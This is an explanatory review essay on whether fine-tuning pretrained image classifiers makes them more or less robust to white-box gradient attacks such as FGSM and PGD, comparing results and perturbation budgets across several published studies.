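# Does fine-tuning a pretrained network change its robustness to white-box gradient attacks such as FGSM?

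## The FGSM attack and the two networks being compared

Fine-tuning is the usual way to build an image classifier when labelled pictures are scarce. An engineer takes a neural network that performs well on a large collection, most often the 1.28 million photographs of ImageNet, and trains it further on the new task. The alternative is to start the same network from random weights and train it only on the new task. Fine-tuning usually brings better accuracy on ordinary pictures, but published studies disagree about whether it also makes a network harder to fool on purpose. Yinghua Zhang, Song and colleagues (2020), in *Two Sides of the Same Coin*, found that fine-tuning improves robustness to the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), a simple attack that uses the network's own gradient. A different team, Zhang, Sang and colleagues (2021), in *ImageNet Pre-training also Transfers Non-robustness*,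 reported the opposite for networks that start from ImageNet weights.

### Adversarial examples and the attacker's budget

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered slightly so that a classifier mislabels it but a person would not. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, traces adversarial examples for linear spam filters to 2004 and effective gradient-based attacks on neural networks to 2013, when two groups found them independently.

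FGSM is a white-box attack, so the attacker knows the network's weights and can compute its gradients. The NIST taxonomy's broader definition also includes knowledge of the training data and hyperparameters. Few real attackers have such access. The taxonomy describes a commercial phishing detector whose attackers cropped, masked and blurred their images without using optimisation. Researchers still use the white-box setting because it tests a system against the worst case.

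When two networks are compared under a white-box attack, the attacker computes a separate perturbation from each network's own gradients. The two networks therefore receive different altered versions of the same photograph, and only the attack procedure and the limit on perturbation size are the same for both.

That limit is the perturbation budget, ε. An image can be written as a list of numbers x, one for each pixel and colour channel, and the attacker's change as δ. An L-infinity budget requires |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every i. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 such numbers, and with ε = 8/255 the attacker may change all of them at once, each by up to 8 of the 255 brightness steps. The budget sets no separate limit on the total change, but the result must still be a valid image, so attackers clip any value that leaves the permitted range.

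*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) justifies small perturbation budgets by the limited precision of stored images. An 8-bit image discards any detail finer than 1/255 of its brightness range, so a classifier should not respond to changes smaller than that.

### One step along the sign of the gradient

The same paper introduced FGSM. Training lowers a loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's output is, by adjusting the weights. FGSM holds the weights fixed and raises the loss by adjusting the image:

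x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(x, y))

Here y is the correct label and ∇ₓ L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, which gives the rate at which the loss changes as each pixel value rises. Backpropagation, which training also uses, computes the whole gradient in a single pass. The attacker uses only the sign of each entry to move that pixel value up or down by ε.

The formula follows from treating the loss as linear near x. Write g for the gradient. Then

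L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + g_dδ_d

Each term involves only one pixel value, so the attacker can maximise the terms one at a time. With |δᵢ| ≤ ε, the largest value of gᵢδᵢ is ε|gᵢ|, which δᵢ = ε · sign(gᵢ) attains. The total gain is ε times the sum of the |gᵢ|, and for an exactly linear loss no other change within the budget does better. The formula discards the gradient's magnitudes because the budget applies to each pixel separately, so moving a pixel with a weak gradient by the full ε still adds a little to the loss and doesn't limit how far the other pixels can move.

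Invisible changes to the inputs can have a large effect on the output because their effects add up. Goodfellow and colleagues considered a linear unit with n inputs and weights of average magnitude m. The attack shifts the unit's output by εmn, which grows with the number of inputs, while the change to each input stays at ε.

Suppose a linear two-class classifier has 3,072 inputs, each with a weight of +0.02 or −0.02. It computes a score, the logit, and picks the first class when the logit is positive. A clean image of the first class has a logit of 1.5, or a probability of about 82%. An attacker who can change each input by up to ε = 8/255 lowers the inputs with positive weights and raises those with negative weights by that amount. Each change lowers the logit by only 0.02 × 8/255, or about 0.0006, but all 3,072 together lower it by about 1.93, to about −0.43. The probability of the correct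 class falls to 39%, and the classifier picks the wrong class. Random noise of the same size, with the direction of each change decided by a coin toss, would typically move the logit by about 0.035, some 55 times less.

Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out that FGSM is exact for this kind of classifier. They trained a logistic regression to tell handwritten 3s from 7s in MNIST, a standard collection of digits. Its error rate was 1.6% on clean images and 99% under FGSM at ε = 0.25. The attack also worked on deep networks, which are not linear. At the same ε, a maxout network, a type of deep network common at the time, misclassified 89.4% of attacked digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%. The researchers took this as evidence that deep networks are vulnerable because they behave almost linearly.

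The linear explanation of FGSM has held up less well than the attack itself. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) examined piecewise-linear networks and counted the linear pieces between an image and its adversarial version. There were many, and FGSM directions tended to cross more of them than random directions did. The linear derivation therefore gives a good first guess at the most damaging change, but no guarantee of finding it, and the guess improves as the budget shrinks. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) observed that at small ε the loss is often linear enough for FGSM to come close to the result of a longer search. At larger budgets the loss can curve within the permitted region, and a network can also have gradients that point in the wrong direction for an attacker, which is known as gradient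 masking.

### Stronger tests of the same network

When the loss curves, an attacker can take several small steps and recompute the gradient after each. Kurakin and colleagues iterated FGSM in this way, and Mądry and colleagues made projected gradient descent (PGD) the standard form. The attacker starts at a random point within the budget. At each step, the attacker adds α · sign(∇ₓ L) for a small step size α, then projects by moving any value more than ε from the original back to that limit. Mądry and colleagues tested PGD on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, using steps of 2 brightness levels within a budget of 8. A network they had trained on attacked images to make it resistant classified 56.1% of test images correctly under FGSM, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty. The network and budget were the same in all three tests, so accuracy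 under any one attack is only an upper bound on accuracy against the best attack the budget allows. To search more widely, they restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The final losses clustered tightly, which led them to conjecture that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better.

PGD still leaves the experimenter to choose a step size and a loss, and a poor choice makes a network look more robust than it is. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, built AutoAttack to remove those choices. It runs four attacks with the same settings for every network. Two are versions of PGD that begin with a step of 2ε and halve it when progress stalls. One maximises cross-entropy loss, and the other maximises a loss that does not change when all the class scores are multiplied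 by a constant. The third attack, FAB, looks for the smallest change that alters the label. The fourth, Square Attack, tries random changes, with up to 5,000 queries per image. It uses no gradients, so misleading gradients cannot affect it. An image counts as broken if any of the four attacks succeeds. For all but one of 49 networks from published defence papers, accuracy under AutoAttack was lower than the original paper had reported, and for 13 the drop exceeded 10 percentage points. Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences, not as the strongest attack possible.

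### Scratch models and fine-tuned models

Pretraining is the first round of training, on the source task. Zhang and colleagues divide a network into a feature extractor, which turns an image into a list of features, and a classifier, the final layer, which turns those features into class scores. The target task usually has different classes, so it needs a new final layer. Full fine-tuning updates both parts, usually with a smaller learning rate for the extractor so that its weights change slowly. What they call partial fine-tuning, more commonly known as linear probing, updates only the final layer. Under linear probing, the gradient that reaches the pixels passes through an extractor that was never trained on the target data, so an attacker exploits whatever weaknesses the source task left there.

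Parameter-efficient fine-tuning lies between the two. The engineer freezes the pretrained weights W₀ and trains a small set of new or selected parameters, so that a layer computes W₀x + ΔWx instead of W₀x. *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* (Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues, 2025) compares five such methods, along with full fine-tuning and linear probing, on a vision transformer, which cuts an image into patches and relates them to each other through attention layers. LoRA restricts ΔW to a product of two thin matrices inside those attention layers. BitFit trains only the bias terms, the constants that each layer adds to its output. Adapters are small trainable modules between the existing layers, and Compacter is a version of them with fewer parameters. (IA)³ learns factors that scale the activations up or down. All 231 networks in the study are fine-tuned, so its results can inform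 how to fine-tune but can't by themselves settle whether to train from scratch instead.

A scratch model has the same architecture as the fine-tuned model but starts from random weights and trains only on the target task. The code for HKUST-KnowComp's 2020 study, *White-box and Black-box Attacks for Transfer Learning*, includes a simple example of each. One digit classifier was trained on MNIST from scratch, and another with the same architecture was trained first on photographed house numbers and then on MNIST.

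A network trained from scratch can easily end up too weak for a fair comparison. A fine-tuned network starts with useful features for recognizing edges and textures, while a scratch network has to learn them from the target data. *Rethinking ImageNet Pre-training* (2018), a study of object detection, calls it "unrealistic and unfair" to expect both to converge at the same speed. Its fine-tuned detectors made about 24 passes over COCO, a large collection of annotated scenes, and its scratch detectors made about 72. The scratch detectors caught up on that schedule, though they still processed far fewer images in total than the fine-tuned ones, whose pretraining alone took a hundred passes over ImageNet.

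The two networks also need different training settings. In *Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (2018), networks trained from scratch generally did best with higher learning rates and stronger weight decay (a penalty on large weights) than fine-tuned networks. More training time always helped the scratch networks but did not always help the fine-tuned ones. A recipe tuned for fine-tuning and applied unchanged to random weights will therefore probably produce an undertrained scratch model.

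However, both studies judged their networks by performance on unaltered images, and a training recipe that maximises this performance may not maximise robustness. The stopping point also matters because robustness shifts as training proceeds, which is why Li and colleagues measured it every 50 steps in early fine-tuning. A fair baseline is therefore a model trained from scratch, with its own tuned settings, until its accuracy levels off. The two networks then differ in learning rate and length of training as well as in starting weights. Identical recipes would avoid this but handicap the scratch model, so careful researchers report the recipes they used and check whether the result holds under other settings.

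### Three measures

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a network classifies correctly. Adversarial accuracy, which many papers call robust accuracy, is the share it still classifies correctly after the attack. An image the network misclassifies before the attack normally counts as an error in both, so low clean accuracy limits adversarial accuracy.

This is awkward when one of two networks has a head start on clean images, as fine-tuned networks usually do. Zhang and colleagues therefore add the decline ratio, the fraction of clean accuracy that the attack destroys:

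decline ratio = (clean accuracy − adversarial accuracy) / clean accuracy

One of their models, trained from scratch to recognise cat and dog breeds, scored 60.62% on clean images and 40.23% under attack. The drop of 20.39 points is 33.6% of its clean accuracy. This percentage is called the decline ratio, and a lower ratio means the model is more robust to the attack.

Adversarial accuracy and the decline ratio can rank two networks differently. Suppose a scratch model falls from 60% to 30% under attack and a fine-tuned model falls from 90% to 36%. The fine-tuned model has the higher adversarial accuracy, so it is the better choice for someone who has to deploy one of them and expects attacks. It also has the worse decline ratio, 60% against 50%, because it lost a larger share of its correct answers. Zhang and colleagues call the ratio the "more balanced" indicator when clean accuracies differ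 widely, which is reasonable if the question is only how fragile a network's correct answers are. But the ratio means little without the two accuracies, because a bad classifier can score well on it. A network that gives the same answer to every image scores 10% on ten equally common classes, before and after any attack, so its decline ratio is a perfect zero. Mądry and colleagues saw small networks collapse into this behaviour when they trained them against PGD.

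### What a given ε means

These figures can be compared across studies only when the budgets are in the same units, and papers scale their pixels differently. Some keep the stored values from 0 to 255, many divide them by 255 to get a range from 0 to 1, and others stretch that range to run from −1 to 1. Dividing ε by the width of the range gives the share of the range that the budget covers. *Two Sides of the Same Coin* uses ε = 0.125 on inputs from −1 to 1, which is equivalent to 0.0625, or about 16/255, on inputs from 0 to 1. A reader who assumed the 0-to-1 range would think the attack twice as strong as it was. The HKUST-KnowComp code is easy to misread in a similar way, since its example commands set eps to 4, 8, 16 and 32. As 32/255 is about 0.1255, the paper's 0.125 is probably the setting of 32 on the −1-to-1 range, which amounts to 16 brightness steps.

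Zhang and colleagues give their budget as ε = 0.5 without a unit, so the unit has to be inferred too. It must be brightness steps out of 255. On a 0-to-1 scale, 0.5 would be enormous, since an attacker who may move each pixel by more than that can turn any picture into uniform grey, as Mądry and colleagues note. But one of Zhang and colleagues' scratch models still classified 57% of CIFAR-10 images correctly under PGD at ε = 0.5.

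| Study | ε as stated | Pixel range | Brightness steps out of 255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues, MNIST | 0.3 | 0 to 1 | 76.5 |
| Goodfellow and colleagues, MNIST | 0.25 | 0 to 1 | 64 |
| *Two Sides of the Same Coin* | 0.125 | −1 to 1 | 16 |
| Mądry and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 8 | 0 to 255 | 8 |
| Li and colleagues | 1/255 | 0 to 1 | 1 |
| Zhang and colleagues, main setting | 0.5 | 0 to 255 (inferred) | 0.5 |

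The two studies that disagree about fine-tuning thus use budgets of 16 brightness steps and half a step, a ratio of about 32. The large MNIST budgets are less extreme than they look, because MNIST images are almost pure black and white and a person can still read the digits after such a change.

The comparison is between two networks with the same architecture and target task. One starts from random weights and the other from weights learned on a source task, and each is trained with a recipe that suits it. An attacker runs FGSM on both, using each network's own gradients and the same ε on the same pixel scale. The question is which network has the higher adversarial accuracy and the lower decline ratio, and whether the starting weights cause the difference.

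## The case that fine-tuning makes a network more robust to FGSM

*Two Sides of the Same Coin* compares models trained from scratch with fine-tuned ones on target tasks with few labelled images. Yinghua Zhang and four co-authors presented the paper at KDD, a data-mining conference, in 2020. They concluded that "fine-tuning effectively enhances model robustness under white-box FGSM attacks". The drawback they described is that an attacker can target a fine-tuned model with adversarial examples made on its source model.

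### Five transfers onto small target sets

Each of the five transfer tasks pairs a source dataset with a target dataset. Some datasets contain digits and others small natural images. The code HKUST-KnowComp published with the paper handles three digit datasets: MNIST, SVHN (colour photographs of house numbers from Google Street View) and USPS (scanned handwritten digits from American mail). The researchers used two architectures: a 5-layer network and a 28-10 wide residual network, which has 28 layers, ten times the usual number of channels, and shortcuts that let a signal skip layers.

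For every target task, the researchers trained one network from random weights and fine-tuned another from source weights. They chose the training settings by clean accuracy and only then ran FGSM. An engineer who wasn't thinking about attacks would choose settings the same way, and the procedure keeps researchers from picking settings that happen to favour one network under attack. It doesn't show whether either network could have become more robust under other settings with little loss of clean accuracy.

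The target sets are tiny by the standards of the field. The smallest has 74 images, or about seven per class in a ten-class task, compared with 60,000 in the full MNIST training set.

The clearest result comes from the transfer from SVHN to MNIST. At ε = 0.125, or 16 brightness steps out of 255, the attacked digits are still legible. The fine-tuned model classified 84.96% of them correctly, compared with 50.86% for the model trained from scratch.

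However, FGSM is the only attack in the study, so both figures are upper bounds on robustness, and the gap between them can shrink or reverse under a stronger attack. The models trained from scratch are also a weak baseline, since a network is unlikely to learn digits well from a small sample. The result applies most directly to an engineer who has that few labels. Earlier and later studies offer some evidence on whether it extends to someone with 50,000 labelled images.

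### What the gain depends on

Four ablations followed the main comparison. Each was a repeat of the experiment with one factor changed: the number of target images, the number of source images, the similarity of the two collections, or the architecture.

With only 50 target images, the fine-tuned model's lead over the model trained from scratch was 4.99 percentage points on clean images and 14.04 points under attack. The attack therefore lowered the scratch model's accuracy by 9.05 points more than the fine-tuned model's. Higher clean accuracy alone can't explain this, because the lead would have shrunk under attack if both models had lost the same fraction of their correct answers.

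If fine-tuning helps because it makes up for missing target data, the benefit should fade as target images become plentiful. *An Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness under Transfer Learning* (Davchev, Korres and colleagues, 2019) compares networks when target images are plentiful. The networks were ResNet-56, a 56-layer residual design for small images, and the target was CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training photographs. One network started from random weights, and the others started from weights learned on CIFAR-100, which has the same size and format but a hundred classes. The attack budget was 0.0625 on pixels scaled from −1 to 1, or about 8 brightness steps.

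The scratch model scored 92.5% on clean images and 20.0% under FGSM. Full fine-tuning gave 92.6% and 18.5%, retraining only the last block of layers gave 91.2% and 18.4%, and linear probing gave 73.1% and 7.4%. None of the fine-tuned networks beat the scratch model under attack. A second training run might reverse the 1.5-point difference between the scratch model and the fully fine-tuned one, so the result is better read as no gain than as harm. It still counts against the general form of the 2020 claim, because the two networks have the same architecture and almost identical clean accuracy.

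The best evidence on how the number of source images affects robustness comes from a much larger experiment at Google. *Understanding Robustness of Transformers for Image Classification* (Bhojanapalli, Chakrabarti et al., 2021) compared vision transformers and residual networks trained on different amounts of data. Some were trained only on ILSVRC-2012, the standard ImageNet collection. Others were first trained on ImageNet-21k, with about 12.8 million images, or JFT-300M, with 300 million, and then fine-tuned on ILSVRC-2012. The first group can serve as the scratch models, here trained on 1.3 million target images instead of a few dozen.

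Bhojanapalli and colleagues attacked 1,000 validation images with white-box FGSM at a budget of one brightness step. Accuracy fell for every network, but networks pretrained on more data kept more of it. The same held under a short PGD attack. The accuracies were only plotted, not listed, so the direction of the effect is clearer than its size. Pretraining on more data also tended to raise clean accuracy, which may account for part of the difference. Still, the benefit appeared even though the baseline had plenty of target data, which removes one objection to the 2020 study.

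**The similarity of source and target.** Going from SVHN to MNIST is a favourable case for transfer because both datasets have the same ten classes, the digits 0 to 9, even though SVHN contains colour photographs and MNIST contains white strokes on black. The fine-tuned model in the main result had therefore learned to distinguish digits before it saw any MNIST image, and fine-tuning only had to adapt that skill to a new style of picture. A network pretrained on ImageNet and adapted to chest X-rays doesn't have this advantage, because the source and target classes differ.

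Davchev and colleagues' two datasets, by contrast, look alike but have different classes. CIFAR-100 and CIFAR-10 both consist of 32 by 32 pixel colour photographs, and fine-tuning brought no gain. In Google's experiment, the source and target overlap again, because ImageNet-21k includes the ILSVRC-2012 photographs. These cases are consistent with the idea that shared classes matter more than similar appearance, but they differ in too many other ways to establish it. The obvious alternative explanation is the amount of source data.

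A result found in only one type of network might be an accident of that design, so the test should be repeated on a second type. Mahmood, Mahmood and Van Dijk (2021) report the widest set of numbers outside the 2020 study, in *On the Robustness of Vision Transformers to Adversarial Examples*. They attacked conventional residual networks and two families of models pretrained on a much larger dataset before fine-tuning. These families are vision transformers (ViT) and Big Transfer models (BiT-M), which are also residual networks.

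Mahmood and colleagues attacked only images that a network had classified correctly, 1,000 for each attack. Their figures therefore give the share of correct answers that stay correct under attack, which is 100% minus the decline ratio, and higher clean accuracy does not in itself raise them. The table below converts Davchev and colleagues' results to the same measure by dividing adversarial accuracy by clean accuracy. All budgets are about 8 brightness steps on CIFAR-10 and about 16 on ImageNet.

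| Target and network | Starting point | Clean accuracy | Correct answers that survive FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-56 (Davchev and colleagues) | Random weights | 92.5% | 21.6% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-56 (Davchev and colleagues) | CIFAR-100 | 92.6% | 20.0% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-56 (Mahmood and colleagues) | Conventional training | 92.8% | 23.0% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-164 | Conventional training | 93.8% | 29.0% |
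| CIFAR-10, ViT-B-32 | Large-scale pretraining | 98.6% | 37.9% |
| CIFAR-10, ViT-L-16 | Large-scale pretraining | 99.1% | 56.3% |
| CIFAR-10, BiT-M-R50x1 | Large-scale pretraining | 97.5% | 66.0% |
| CIFAR-10, BiT-M-R101x3 | Large-scale pretraining | 98.7% | 85.2% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | Conventional training | 74.5% | 11.8% |
| ImageNet, BiT-M-R50x1 | Large-scale pretraining | 79.9% | 28.7% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-152 | Conventional training | 77.0% | 18.1% |
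| ImageNet, BiT-M-R152x4 | Large-scale pretraining | 85.3% | 60.9% |

Two teams independently obtained nearly the same figure for a conventionally trained ResNet-56, which suggests that the CIFAR-10 rows are comparable. On CIFAR-10, every network with large-scale pretraining kept a larger share of its correct answers under attack than any conventionally trained network did. The lowest share among the pretrained networks was 37.9%, and the highest among the conventional ones was 29.0%.

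Most of these pairs confound pretraining with size. ResNet-56 has under a million parameters, while BiT-M-R50x1 has about 23 million, and Bhojanapalli and colleagues found that larger networks tend to resist attack better. The fairest pair is ResNet-50 and BiT-M-R50x1 on ImageNet, which have about the same depth and width. The pretrained network kept 28.7% of its correct answers and the conventional one 11.8%, a difference of 16.9 points. Moving from BiT-M-R50x1 to the far larger BiT-M-R152x4, also pretrained, added another 32.2 points, so size made about twice as much difference as pretraining did in the fairest pair. The Big Transfer models also have their own internal design and training recipe, so pretraining may not account for the whole 16.9 points. On CIFAR-10, the pretrained networks also led under BPDA, an attack designed to get around gradient masking, keeping 13.4% to 28.7% of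 their correct answers while the conventional networks kept 5.0% and 5.4%. Under PGD the lead nearly disappeared, since every network in the CIFAR-10 group kept 1.8% or less.

The architecture also affects how much damage a single step does. Among networks pretrained on ImageNet-21k, Bhojanapalli and colleagues found that residual networks withstood FGSM better than transformers did, while transformers withstood PGD better. They suggest this may be because the first layer of a vision transformer applies one large linear operation to each patch of the image. A single gradient then tends to describe a pattern coordinated across a whole region, which FGSM can apply in one step. This explanation fits Mahmood and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results, in which both BiT-M networks scored higher under FGSM than all four vision transformers.

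Among networks trained only on ILSVRC-2012, transformers instead resisted attack better than residual networks of equal size. If adding ImageNet-21k reverses that order, residual networks must have gained more from the extra pretraining, at least under FGSM. We therefore can't assume that a transformer would benefit by the same amount as the two networks in the 2020 study, even if the direction is the same.

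Comparing fine-tuned networks only with each other cannot show whether pretraining improves robustness. In *Systematic Evaluation of Robustness in Fine-tuned Models*, John and Behmanush (2026) fine-tuned ImageNet-pretrained ResNet50, DenseNet-121 and MobileNet-V2 for up to 60 passes over CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, MNIST and SVHN, then attacked them at perturbation budgets from 0.001 to 0.5. On CIFAR-10, the best accuracies under FGSM were 48.22% for ResNet50, 50.79% for DenseNet-121 and 36.81% for MobileNet-V2. They trained no networks from scratch, so these differences concern only the choice of pretrained network.

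The absolute numbers may also be unreliable. DenseNet-121 scored 88.37% on clean CIFAR-10 images but at most 50.76% under random noise at any budget. The smallest budget is well below one brightness step on any common pixel scale, and noise that faint should leave accuracy almost unchanged. Something in the evaluation other than the attack probably lowered the scores, perhaps a difference in how it prepared the images.

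### More data in total

*Two Sides of the Same Coin* offers two explanations for the gain. The first is that a fine-tuned network has seen more training data, counting the source and target images together. It cites *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt et al., 2018), which shows that learning to be robust can take far more examples than learning to be accurate.

Schmidt and colleagues proved this for a simple model of classification. The model has two classes of points, normally distributed around opposite centres in d dimensions, one for each pixel value. Under their assumptions about the noise, a single labelled example is enough to learn a classifier that is accurate on clean points. If an attacker may shift every coordinate by a fixed ε, the number of examples needed to learn an accurate classifier grows roughly with √d. For a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels,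 d is 3,072 and √d is about 55. When noise is random, the effects of small errors in the estimated centres largely cancel out, but an attacker can line up thousands of small shifts with those errors.

This fits the setting of the 2020 study well. A target set of 74 images may be enough for passable clean accuracy but much too small for robustness, in which case extra data should make a bigger difference under attack than on clean images. The ablation with 50 target images is consistent with this, as the gap grew from 4.99 points on clean images to 14.04 under attack.

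But the theorem assumes that all the examples come from the task the attacker targets. SVHN photographs differ from MNIST digits, so an SVHN image can add less robustness on MNIST than another MNIST image would, and the theorem doesn't determine how much less. The theorem also concerns how well any learning method could do with a given number of examples. Ordinary training on clean images doesn't aim at robustness, so it may not achieve the robustness that the extra data makes possible.

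The other experiments give the explanation mixed support. Davchev and colleagues doubled the total number of images, from 50,000 to 100,000, and saw no gain in robustness. Google's researchers started with 1.3 million target images and added roughly ten or two hundred times as many, and robustness rose. Source data may have to far outnumber target data before it helps. That would explain the large gains from transfers onto tiny target sets, but not the harm Zhang and colleagues found in 2021, since their ImageNet source was also far larger than a target such as CIFAR-10. The total number of images is therefore at most one of the factors.

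### Smaller input gradients

The second explanation concerns the gradient of the loss with respect to the input image, which FGSM exploits. The researchers computed the norm (overall size) of this gradient for each image and plotted histograms for the scratch and fine-tuned models. The fine-tuned models had smaller gradients. A histogram is more informative than an average here because a few images with enormous gradients could dominate the average, even if most images looked the same in both networks.

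Under a linear approximation, one FGSM step of size ε raises the loss by about ε‖g‖₁, where g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input and ‖g‖₁, its L1 norm, is the sum of the absolute values of its entries. Halving every entry of g therefore halves this increase. A small L2 norm, ‖g‖₂ (the square root of the sum of squares), also limits the increase, because ‖g‖₁ is at most √d · ‖g‖₂, where d is the number of entries in g.

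Suppose a network's loss on a 784-pixel digit image is 0.1, so it gives the correct class a probability of about 90%. If the gradient entries have an average absolute value of 0.01, an FGSM step of ε = 0.125 adds 784 × 0.01 × 0.125 = 0.98 to the loss, raising it from 0.1 to 1.08. The probability of the correct class drops to 34%, and another digit may well overtake it. In an equally confident network with gradients half as large, the loss rises only to 0.59 and the probability drops only to 55%, so no other class can win.

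This is persuasive as an account of the mechanism, but it nearly restates the result. When the loss is nearly linear, "FGSM does little damage" and "the gradient is small" are almost the same statement, and the histograms don't show why pretraining should produce smaller gradients. The first explanation could supply that cause. A model trained from scratch on a few dozen digits may rely on whatever pixels happen to separate them, so small changes to those pixels sharply change its output. A network that has already learned strokes and shapes from tens of thousands of house numbers needs to rely less on such incidental pixels. The histograms are compatible with this explanation, but equally compatible with the fine-tuned model merely being more confident in its answers, since high confidence also shrinks the gradient of the loss.

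## The case that fine-tuning makes a network less robust

The main evidence that fine-tuning makes a network less robust comes from Zhang and colleagues (AAAI 2023). They trained a ResNet-18 in three ways on each of seven datasets: from random weights, from ImageNet weights with only the final layer trainable, and from ImageNet weights with the whole network trainable. Compared with training from scratch, full fine-tuning gave better accuracy on clean images on six of the seven datasets, but worse accuracy under attack on all seven.

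### Seven datasets, two attacks

Five of the datasets contain ordinary photographs: Pets (cat and dog breeds), NICO (animals and vehicles in varied surroundings), Flowers, Cars and Food. The sixth is CIFAR-10. The researchers made the seventh, Alphabet, because they wanted one very simple task with plenty of data. They shifted the 26 English letters around and added random noise to produce 1,000 training images and 200 test images per letter.

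Their main attack was PGD with ten iterations and a budget of half a brightness step. They also ran FGSM at the same budget and at 2 brightness steps. For each type of network, they tried several combinations of learning rates and optimisers and reported the highest accuracy, so the networks trained from scratch were not limited to settings meant for fine-tuning. The table gives the percentage of test images that the scratch and fully fine-tuned networks classified correctly, with both attacks at half a brightness step.

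| Dataset | Scratch, clean | Scratch, PGD | Scratch, FGSM | Fine-tuned, clean | Fine-tuned, PGD | Fine-tuned, FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pets | 60.62 | 40.23 | 38.18 | 89.78 | 15.70 | 26.25 |
| NICO | 81.29 | 53.45 | 51.88 | 94.27 | 28.33 | 39.02 |
| Flowers | 61.29 | 55.96 | 55.20 | 91.98 | 27.86 | 39.00 |
| Cars | 74.54 | 53.61 | 52.20 | 81.25 | 18.57 | 25.06 |
| Food | 74.52 | 28.24 | 28.86 | 78.93 | 22.30 | 12.19 |
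| CIFAR-10 | 95.44 | 57.33 | 63.10 | 95.54 | 1.34 | 24.52 |
| Alphabet | 100.00 | 99.92 | 99.87 | 99.94 | 2.90 | 75.83 |

The CIFAR-10 results are the easiest to interpret because the network trained from scratch and the fine-tuned network are equally accurate on clean images, at about 95.5%. Under PGD, the scratch network classified 57.33% of the images correctly and the fine-tuned network 1.34%. On Pets, the fine-tuned network had higher clean accuracy than the scratch network (89.78% versus 60.62%) but lower adversarial accuracy (15.70% versus 40.23%).

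FGSM, which takes a single step, produces the same ranking. At half a brightness step, the fine-tuned model did worse than the scratch model on all seven datasets, by between 12 points (Pets) and 39 points (CIFAR-10). At 2 brightness steps it did worse on six, scoring 9.34% on CIFAR-10 against the scratch model's 22.02%. The exception was Food, where the fine-tuned model scored 4.97% and the scratch model 4.29%, but this is weak evidence because both mislabelled about 95% of the images. The scratch model also did better under AutoAttack on six of the seven datasets. FGSM gave the opposite ranking in *Two Sides of the Same Coin*, so the choice of attack alone can't explain why the two studies disagree.

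The size of the gap depends on the attack. For the scratch models, the FGSM and PGD figures were within 6 points of each other on every dataset. For the fine-tuned models, they differed widely. On Alphabet, for example, 75.83% of the images survived FGSM and only 2.90% survived PGD. Testing with FGSM alone would have underestimated how much fine-tuning reduced robustness. Oddly, the fine-tuned Food model scored higher under PGD than under FGSM, although PGD's ten steps should normally do at least as much damage as FGSM's one. The PGD figures are the best over several training settings, so the two numbers may come from different training runs.

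### Why linear probing did worst

Networks with only the final layer retrained (linear probing) were even less robust. Under PGD, they classified at most 10.34% of the images correctly on any dataset, and none on CIFAR-10 or Alphabet. Their decline ratios ranged from 89% to 100%. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend full fine-tuning. Davchev and colleagues had also found linear probing the weakest option on CIFAR-10, using a different source dataset and network.

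Nern, Georgi and colleagues (2022), in *On Transfer of Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Downstream Tasks*, proved that the robustness of the underlying features can limit the robustness of any linear classifier on top of them, however the pretraining was done. A simple calculation gives the idea. Write f(x) for the features of an image and wᵢ for the weights that the final layer uses to score class i. When an attacker changes x to x′, the gap between the scores of classes i and j changes by

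(wᵢ − wⱼ) · (f(x′) − f(x)),

which is at most ‖wᵢ − wⱼ‖ · ‖f(x′) − f(x)‖. The classifier is safe on that image if the original gap between the correct class and each other class is larger than this. An engineer who trains only the final layer can choose the weights w but has no influence over how far the features move. Larger weights don't help, because they widen the original gap and the attacker's effect on it by the same factor. If a small change to the picture moves the frozen features a long way, the final layer has to find directions in which the classes lie far apart and the attacker can't push much, and such directions may not exist.

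Full fine-tuning can also change the features. In these experiments, it recovered part of the lost robustness, but only a small part on CIFAR-10 and Alphabet.

### Features that predict the label but break easily

Zhang and colleagues blame non-robust features carried over from ImageNet. The idea comes from Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled so that it has mean 0 and variance 1 over the dataset. For a task with two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if

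E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ for some ρ > 0,

meaning that on average its sign agrees with the label. It is robustly useful if the agreement survives when an attacker picks the worst permitted change δ for each image:

E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ for some γ > 0.

A non-robust feature is useful but not robustly useful.

Suppose a feature f averages +0.3 on cats and −0.3 on dogs, and an attacker can shift it by 0.5 in either direction. The feature helps classify clean images, but the attack lowers the average of y · f, where y is +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, from 0.3 to −0.2, so the feature now tends to point to the wrong class. Under the same shift, a feature that averages +0.9 and −0.9 would fall only to 0.4 and would still be useful. Ordinary training favors the second feature only because it predicts better, and it will use both if both lower the loss.

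Ilyas and colleagues tested whether such features exist in real photographs. They took each CIFAR-10 photograph, chose a class at random, and perturbed the image slightly until an ordinary network assigned it to that class. They then labelled the altered image with the new class, so a typical entry looked to a person like a dog labelled "cat". A fresh network trained on these images scored 63.3% on unaltered photographs with their correct labels, compared with 95.3% for normal training and 10% for guessing. The perturbations were almost the only thing that connected the training images to their labels, so they must have contained patterns that also occur in real photographs and help to identify their classes.

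The perturbations might also have carried faint traces of visible features, so Ilyas and colleagues made a second version in which the new label depended on the old one, for instance by labelling every dog image as a cat. A network that learned from the visible shapes in this version would call dogs cats and fail on the real test images. The network trained on it still scored 43.7% on those images.

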